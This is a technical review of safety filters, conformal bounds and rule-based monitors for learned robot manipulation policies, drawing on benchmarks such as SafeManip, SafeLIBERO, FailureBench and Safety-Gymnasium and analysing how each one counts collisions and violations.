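Some hazards don't show up in an image. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tip an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model trained only on images rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the actions that caused one. With a touch sensor on the finger, this happened only once. Adjusting the image-only filter to allow for its poor predictions made it safer but more cautious. This is hard to avoid because a safe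 and an unsafe situation may share one latent state, and the filter then has to treat both alike (*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, 2026).

A world model can also be wrong because its training data contained nothing like the present situation. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a simulated car driving into an area missing from the training data, where the world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. To guard against such errors, they train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions differ. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the action as a failure, just like a spill. The value function then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

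In a test that replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had made a Jenga tower collapse, the tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier filter but in only 8% with the new one. In a simulated block task, failures dropped from 41% without a filter to 30% with the earlier version and 20% with the new one, while unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. If even the safest action leads to an unfamiliar situation, the robot can halt and ask for help, but halting doesn't stop a tower that is already falling.

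Seo and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee that familiar situations will rarely count as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms, but not how many dangerous situations the filter will miss.

Such misses do occur, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions continued to agree until the car crashed.

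Cao and Bansal measure the error directly instead. At every step, their filter compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one computed from the new camera image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on the errors so far, and uses the lowest value of $V$ inside the ball. When the predictions get worse, the ball grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

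They tried this in 480 runs with a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They again replayed recorded motions, some of which had thrown the tomato past the bin. When the dustpan jerked suddenly, the original latent filter could rarely prevent a miss, while the new filter and the disagreement method usually could. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other methods prevented only half as many misses as the new filter. But the filter reacts only to errors that have already appeared, and it cannot correct a throw once the tomato has left the dustpan.

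### Turning measured error into a bound

A shield can also keep a simple physical model and enlarge its predictions until they cover what testers have measured. A model is *reachset-conformant* if its reachable sets contain everything the real system does. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) requires this for all admissible starting states and inputs. If a conformant model's reachable sets contain no unsafe states, the real system can't reach one either.

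*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) does this for a robot that hits a wooden board. The model has two modes, one with contact and one without, and treats the contact as a spring with a damper. It allows for bounded errors in the motion, the sensors and the switch between modes. An optimiser finds the smallest error bounds for which the reachable sets contain every recorded measurement.

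A model built from ten recordings, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s, also contained every held-back measurement at three speeds in between. It failed at 0.25 m/s because the impact tilted the robot's mounting, which none of the ten recordings had shown. Adding one recording at 0.25 m/s solved the problem. Adding one recording from a second, larger robot produced a model that contained all of that robot's measurements except for a height that left the predicted range by less than 0.2 mm for 0.05 s.

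The same approach suits the coasting cart. Suppose the cart stops after 3.1 to 3.8 m in 19 test runs from 1 m/s. A model with a rolling resistance between 0.0134 and 0.0164 covers all 19 runs and also limits the stopping distance from other speeds, such as to 1.4 m from 0.6 m/s. These limits hold as long as the true resistance stays in that range, which no finite number of tests can prove, though tests can disprove it, as they did with the tilting mounting.

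*Conformal prediction* gives a weaker promise but needs no assumption about the physics. Suppose the team predicts 3.4 m for every run, and the largest error in the 19 runs is 0.4 m. If a twentieth run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest error. The new run therefore stays within 0.4 m of the prediction with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with $n$ runs and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the bound is the $k$-th smallest error, where

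$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no finite bound. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 thus takes at least 9,999 runs.

A planner can add such a bound to its clearances. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds the gap between planned and actual trajectories in this way and tightens the planner's constraints accordingly.

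The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the runs would be just as probable in any other order. A waxed floor or a worn wheel breaks this condition, and no one could detect the change from the 19 old runs. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to world models, also restricts plans to latent states similar to those in the calibration data.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of test runs. A team that does 19 runs has about a 14% chance of getting a bound that covers less than 90% of future runs.

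The coverage guarantee is also an average over situations. If one motion in ten involves contact, a bound that covers every free motion but only half of the contacts still reaches 95% coverage overall. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) addresses this by accounting for contact during calibration. In simulations of a marble in a labyrinth and a peg going into a hole, its predictions reached the required coverage both in and out of contact. The method assumes the robot's current state is known exactly, and it predicts only one step ahead.

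A collision rule has to hold for the whole motion. A designer can cover 100 steps with 95% probability by requiring 99.95% at each step, but this makes the bounds wide. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), which plans paths around other moving agents, identifies this as a possible source of excess caution. The designer can instead treat the largest error in each complete run as one measurement, which gives a single bound for the whole run but requires many complete runs.

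Cao and Bansal prove a weaker guarantee, which limits how often the true latent state may fall outside the ball. For a 10 s run with the settings from the tomato experiment, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the state is outside the ball in at most 56% of the steps. This limit is too loose to add much to the experimental evidence.

Finally, a filter can undermine its own calibration, because its interventions make the robot move in ways that may be missing from the recorded runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this can break exchangeability. A team can reduce the problem by recording the calibration runs with the filter switched on. But changing the bound also changes when the filter intervenes, so the team has to record again to check that the new bound still holds.

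## How often do learned robot policies break rules about the objects they handle?

A filter has less to correct if the policy rarely breaks the rules. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven learned policies break them in simulated kitchens and tabletop scenes. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm motions. Researchers usually judge them by whether they finish the task, so a robot that puts a bowl in the cabinet gets full marks even if it drags the bowl across other objects on the counter.

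### Four rules about handling objects

The rules are written in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which is related to STL and applies to recordings that have a last step. It has the same main operators as STL, but its predicates are only true or false, so it gives no robustness value. Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for eight kinds of hazard, including hygiene and reaching into half-open drawers. Four of the templates apply most directly to manipulated objects.

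| Rule | Template |
|---|---|
| Collision | $\mathcal{G}\,\neg(\text{collision} \vee \text{bad\_contact})$ |
| Grasp stability | $\mathcal{G}\,(\text{grasped} \Rightarrow (\text{stable\_grasp}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{released}))$ |
| Release stability | $\mathcal{G}\,(\text{released} \Rightarrow \mathcal{F}\,\text{settled})$ |
| Containment | $\mathcal{G}\,(\text{transfer} \Rightarrow \mathcal{F}\,\text{contained})$ |

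Taken literally, these formulas would misjudge many runs. If a recording ends while the robot is still holding a mug securely, "stable until released" is false because the robot never released the mug. The working version therefore also accepts a grasp that stays stable until the recording ends. A program can detect a violation of "eventually" only at the last step, so the working version sets a deadline of 5 s.

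The grasp template could also let a program mistake a slip for a release, for example when a mug slips out of the gripper's closed fingers and lands on the counter. A second rule therefore requires that whenever a grasp ends, either the gripper is opening or something else already supports the object. Refinements like this turn the ten templates into 20 working rules.

Like the cart rule, the release rule sets a time limit for the object to settle, but it doesn't require the object to stay clear of people in the meantime. A robot that releases a mug 30 cm above a counter satisfies both the release rule and the slip rule if the mug comes to rest in time.

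### From simulator state to true or false

The monitor computes its predicates 20 times per simulated second from data that the policy never receives, such as exact positions, speeds and a complete list of touching surfaces.

In the kitchen simulator RoboCasa365, the collision predicate covers contact by the arm and by the object in the gripper. The monitor ignores permitted contacts, such as the gripper touching the object it should pick up, or that object touching the shelf it should go on. Any other contact counts as a violation only if it lasts for more than 20 steps, or one second. There is no force threshold, so a carried pan that strikes a bottle and immediately knocks it away doesn't break the rule, but one that rests lightly against the bottle for two seconds does. Contacts between a pushed or dropped object and its surroundings don't count, because the robot isn't grasping the object.

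The stable-grasp rule requires the object to move with the hand. At each step, the monitor predicts where the object should be if it were fixed to the gripper, and allows an error of up to 3 cm and 0.3 rad. Each prediction starts from the object's actual position at the previous step, so at 20 steps per second an object can slide through the fingers at almost 0.6 m/s without breaking this rule. It breaks the slip rule only when it falls out.

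An object counts as settled when something suitable supports it, it moves at less than 0.05 m/s and 0.25 rad/s relative to that support, and the gripper is more than 1 cm away. A tool that has just slipped from the gripper doesn't count because nothing supports it. But an object only has to be slow for one time step, so a bottle rocking on its base can count as settled at the end of a swing.

To check containment, the monitor detects when contents leave a container the robot is holding, or when a tap or coffee machine starts to pour. Solid contents must come to rest in a suitable receiver within 5 s. Where the simulator has no liquid to track, the monitor checks only that the cup is upright and under the spout.

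### An automaton that starts again after a violation

A standard program converts each formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states that switches between them as predicates change. For grasp stability, the automaton stays in its first state while the gripper is empty, moves to a second when a grasp begins, and returns to the first after a clean release. If the grasp becomes unstable, the automaton moves to a third state and stays there, because an "always" rule cannot become true again once it is broken.

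Marking a run as violated from the first violation onward is logically correct, but it records only one violation whether the robot fumbles one mug or ten. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery formula. For an unstable grasp, recovery means that the object moves with the hand again or that the grasp has ended. The monitor records each violation and its duration, then resets the automaton after recovery.

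It also counts *triggered events*, the occasions on which a rule applied. The main measure for a rule $\varphi$ is

$$\frac{V_\varphi}{N_\varphi} = \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{triggered events}}.$$

A robot with five unstable grasps out of 100 has a violation rate of 0.05, while a robot with two out of ten has a higher rate, 0.2, despite fewer violations. If violations weren't divided by the number of grasps, a policy that hardly moved would look very safe.

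The correction works less well for collisions because the triggering event is an unintended contact, so the ratio is roughly the share of unintended contacts that last more than a second. A robot with one long contact and one brief knock scores 0.5, while a robot with one long contact and 20 brief knocks scores 0.05. The second robot gets the lower, better score only because it has more brief knocks, which do not make it safer for someone standing nearby.

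### Success and safety

The test covered 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with 50 runs per task for each policy. All seven policies ran on LIBERO, but only five ran on RoboCasa365.

| | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per policy | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Runs with at least one violation | 29–42% | 3–27% |
| Correlation of task success with violations per event | +0.66 | −0.99 |

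On LIBERO, the policies that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules per event. In the kitchens, they tended to break more, but with five policies the correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The data don't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the most capable policies are often the least safe on complex tasks. But they also give no sign that better policies are safer in the kitchens, which is reason enough not to substitute task success for a safety test.

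Huang and colleagues tested three versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model that differed only in their training. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the overall rate of violations stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 per event. Grasp-stability violations fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per event, while containment violations rose from 0.038 to 0.082. The version with the highest success rate still broke at least one rule in 35.5% of its runs.

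For every policy, failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per event as successful runs. Successful runs still had between 0.007 and 0.041 violations per event. In tasks that involve plating or serving food, successful runs had a higher rate than all runs combined, at about 0.10 compared with 0.06.

In RoboCasa365, the share of runs with a violation also rose with task length, from 12% for single-step tasks to 60% for the longest. Some increase is inevitable, since a longer task gives the robot more chances to break a rule, but violations per event also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075. Part of the rise in violations per event may come from the recipes rather than clumsier handling. Some cooking tasks require the robot to touch raw food, and the hygiene rule then gives more than one violation per event. If the pooled figures include that rule, as they appear to, tasks with more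 cooking would have a higher rate however well the robot handled its objects.

Robots had by far the most opportunities to break the collision rule, with 8 to 19 collision events per kitchen run, compared with about two releases. The violation rate per event was similar for collisions and releases. When robots broke the collision rule, they did so three to four times in the same run on average, whereas they broke most other rules only once.

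A long prompt listing the safety rules reduced GR00T's violation rate only slightly, from 71.8% with its ordinary instructions to 65.1%, and cut its success rate from 43.9% to 6.9%. The figures for ordinary instructions differ from those given above for what appears to be the same version of GR00T, so only the comparison between prompts is informative.

### How reliable is the monitor?

Huang and colleagues also ran the monitor on recordings of people steering the simulated robots. In the kitchens, it reported violations in 0.73% of rule checks, compared with 6.6% for the learned policies. On LIBERO, the rates were 0.10% for people and 0.8% for the policies. A reviewer checked all 81 violations in the human recordings and 19 cases in which the monitor had found none, and judged the monitor correct in every case.

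This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms, at least in human-controlled runs. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor rarely misses violations, because 19 correct cases are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 15%. The reviewer could also see the monitor's verdict and predicate timelines during the review, which makes agreement more likely.

Huang and colleagues varied seven thresholds one at a time. Changing six of them did not alter any verdict in the human recordings, but doubling the seventh, the one-second tolerance for contact, lowered agreement with the reviewer to 75%. They had set this tolerance at the 90th percentile of measured contact durations, so about nine in ten contacts were too short to count. That may be reasonable when a spoon brushes a plate, but in the 2024 draft of the ISO standard, the whole transient phase of a contact with a person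 lasts only half a second.

### What other benchmarks count as a collision

A low collision rate is informative about a carried or pushed object only if the benchmark counts that object's collisions. Several popular benchmarks differ on whether they count them.

| Benchmark | What counts | Does a hit by the manipulated object count? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeManip on RoboCasa365 | Unintended contact for over 1 s | Yes if held, no if pushed or dropped |
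| SafeManip on LIBERO | Unintended contact by the arm for over 1 s | No |
| SafeLIBERO | The obstacle moves more than 1 mm | Yes |
| FailureBench, wall task | The pushed object hits the wall | Yes |
| FailureBench, vase task | Any collision with the vase | Yes, by its wording |
| Safety-Gymnasium, hardest push task | The robot touches a pillar or enters a hazard zone | No |

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced SafeLIBERO in *VLSA*. Two teams have used this tabletop benchmark to measure the effect of adding a held object to a filter. It adds an obstacle to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target object or in the robot's path. The collision check published with SafeLIBERO compares the obstacle's position with its starting position, so it counts a push whether it came from the arm or from a milk carton in the gripper. The check follows only one obstacle, so it doesn't record a collision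 if the robot knocks over a different object.

Hu and colleagues also built a safety layer called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, depth cameras locate it, and the program encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid of fixed size surrounds the gripper, and a control barrier function keeps the two apart. With full control of the hand's position and rotation, collision-free runs rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, but success in the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues note that AEGIS can push the arm into positions that rarely occur in the policy's training data, where the policy may behave erratically.

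The benchmark therefore counts collisions that the safety layer doesn't try to prevent. The gripper's ellipsoid extends 6 to 12 cm from its centre. It may cover part of a small object, but it doesn't grow when the robot picks up a bottle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in locating the obstacle, and some to the rest of the arm. The held object is another likely cause, given how much the two later teams gained by including it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) also uses an ellipsoid matched to the gripper. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and counts any run that "contacted any non-target obstacle". This wording doesn't specify whether a run counts if only the held object touches an obstacle.

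FailureBench, from *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), defines failure by what happens to the objects. In one task, the robot pushes a fragile object to a target behind a wall, and the run fails if the object hits the wall. In another, it must push an object past a vase without any collision with the vase. The other two tasks use a puck and a rolling ball, and a run fails if the puck or ball leaves a marked area. The ball task is the closest to the coasting cart, because the ball can leave the area well after the robot has stopped touching it.

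Li and colleagues trained a world model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a second policy to take over when one is likely. During a million steps of further training in simulation, this reduced failed runs by 43.6% on average, but each task still had between 879 and 3,393 failed runs, with the most in the wall task. These counts come from trial-and-error learning and don't measure how often a finished policy fails. On a real arm, with 50 training runs per task, failures fell by 73.1%. The training penalizes every failure equally, whether it is a light touch or a crash.

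The push tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used suite by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), come closest to the original corridor problem. A robot has to push a box to a goal among pillars and hazard zones. According to the *Geom* page of the suite's documentation, the robot incurs a cost when it touches a pillar or when its distance from the centre of a hazard zone is less than the zone's radius. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines the pillar cost by the robot's contact. Neither definition mentions the box. In the easier of the two push tasks with obstacles, touching the single pillar incurs no cost, according to the documentation's *Push* page.

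In *engine.py*, the code of the older Safety Gym suite on which Safety-Gymnasium builds, the box is 0.4 m wide by default and a hazard zone has a radius of 0.3 m. If the robot pushes the front edge of the box to the centre of the zone, the robot's centre is still more than 0.4 m away, outside the zone, so it incurs no cost. The reward for bringing the box closer to the goal may even encourage pushing it into the zone. An algorithm could reach zero cost in these tasks while repeatedly ramming the box into pillars. The older code also has a setting that adds a cost for the speed of a vase, which would register a hit by the box, but the push tasks contain no vases.

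Collision checks can easily include the handled object. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) tests both the pusher and the exact outline of the pushed block against a hazard zone, while allowing normal contact between the pusher and the block.

### From simulated kitchens to people

None of these scenes contains a person. The nearest equivalent is a test by Li and colleagues in which someone moved a decorative flower as an obstacle for a real arm. Unlike a bottle or vase, a person can step backwards, reach for the object or get clamped against a counter. A benchmark that records contact but not force or energy also can't show whether a collision would have hurt someone. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same kind of policy, lists contact dynamics and unpredictable human behaviour among the things its simulation can't fully capture.

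On a real robot, the predicates would also have to be computed from imperfect sensor data. Suppose a mug rolls along a counter at 0.08 m/s, which is 4 mm per step. If camera error makes one step look like 2 mm, the measured speed is 0.04 m/s, below the settling threshold. Since one slow step is enough, the monitor would accept the release while the mug was still rolling towards the edge. Huang and colleagues say that anyone using the rules on hardware must measure how such errors affect the verdicts.

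Huang and colleagues run the monitor on recordings, so it cannot prevent accidents. Even with perfect sensors, the same automaton running live would often respond too late. To avoid false alarms, it waits five steps, or 0.25 s, before it registers that a grasp has ended. In that time, a tool dropped from 1.2 m falls 31 cm, and it lands 0.24 s later.
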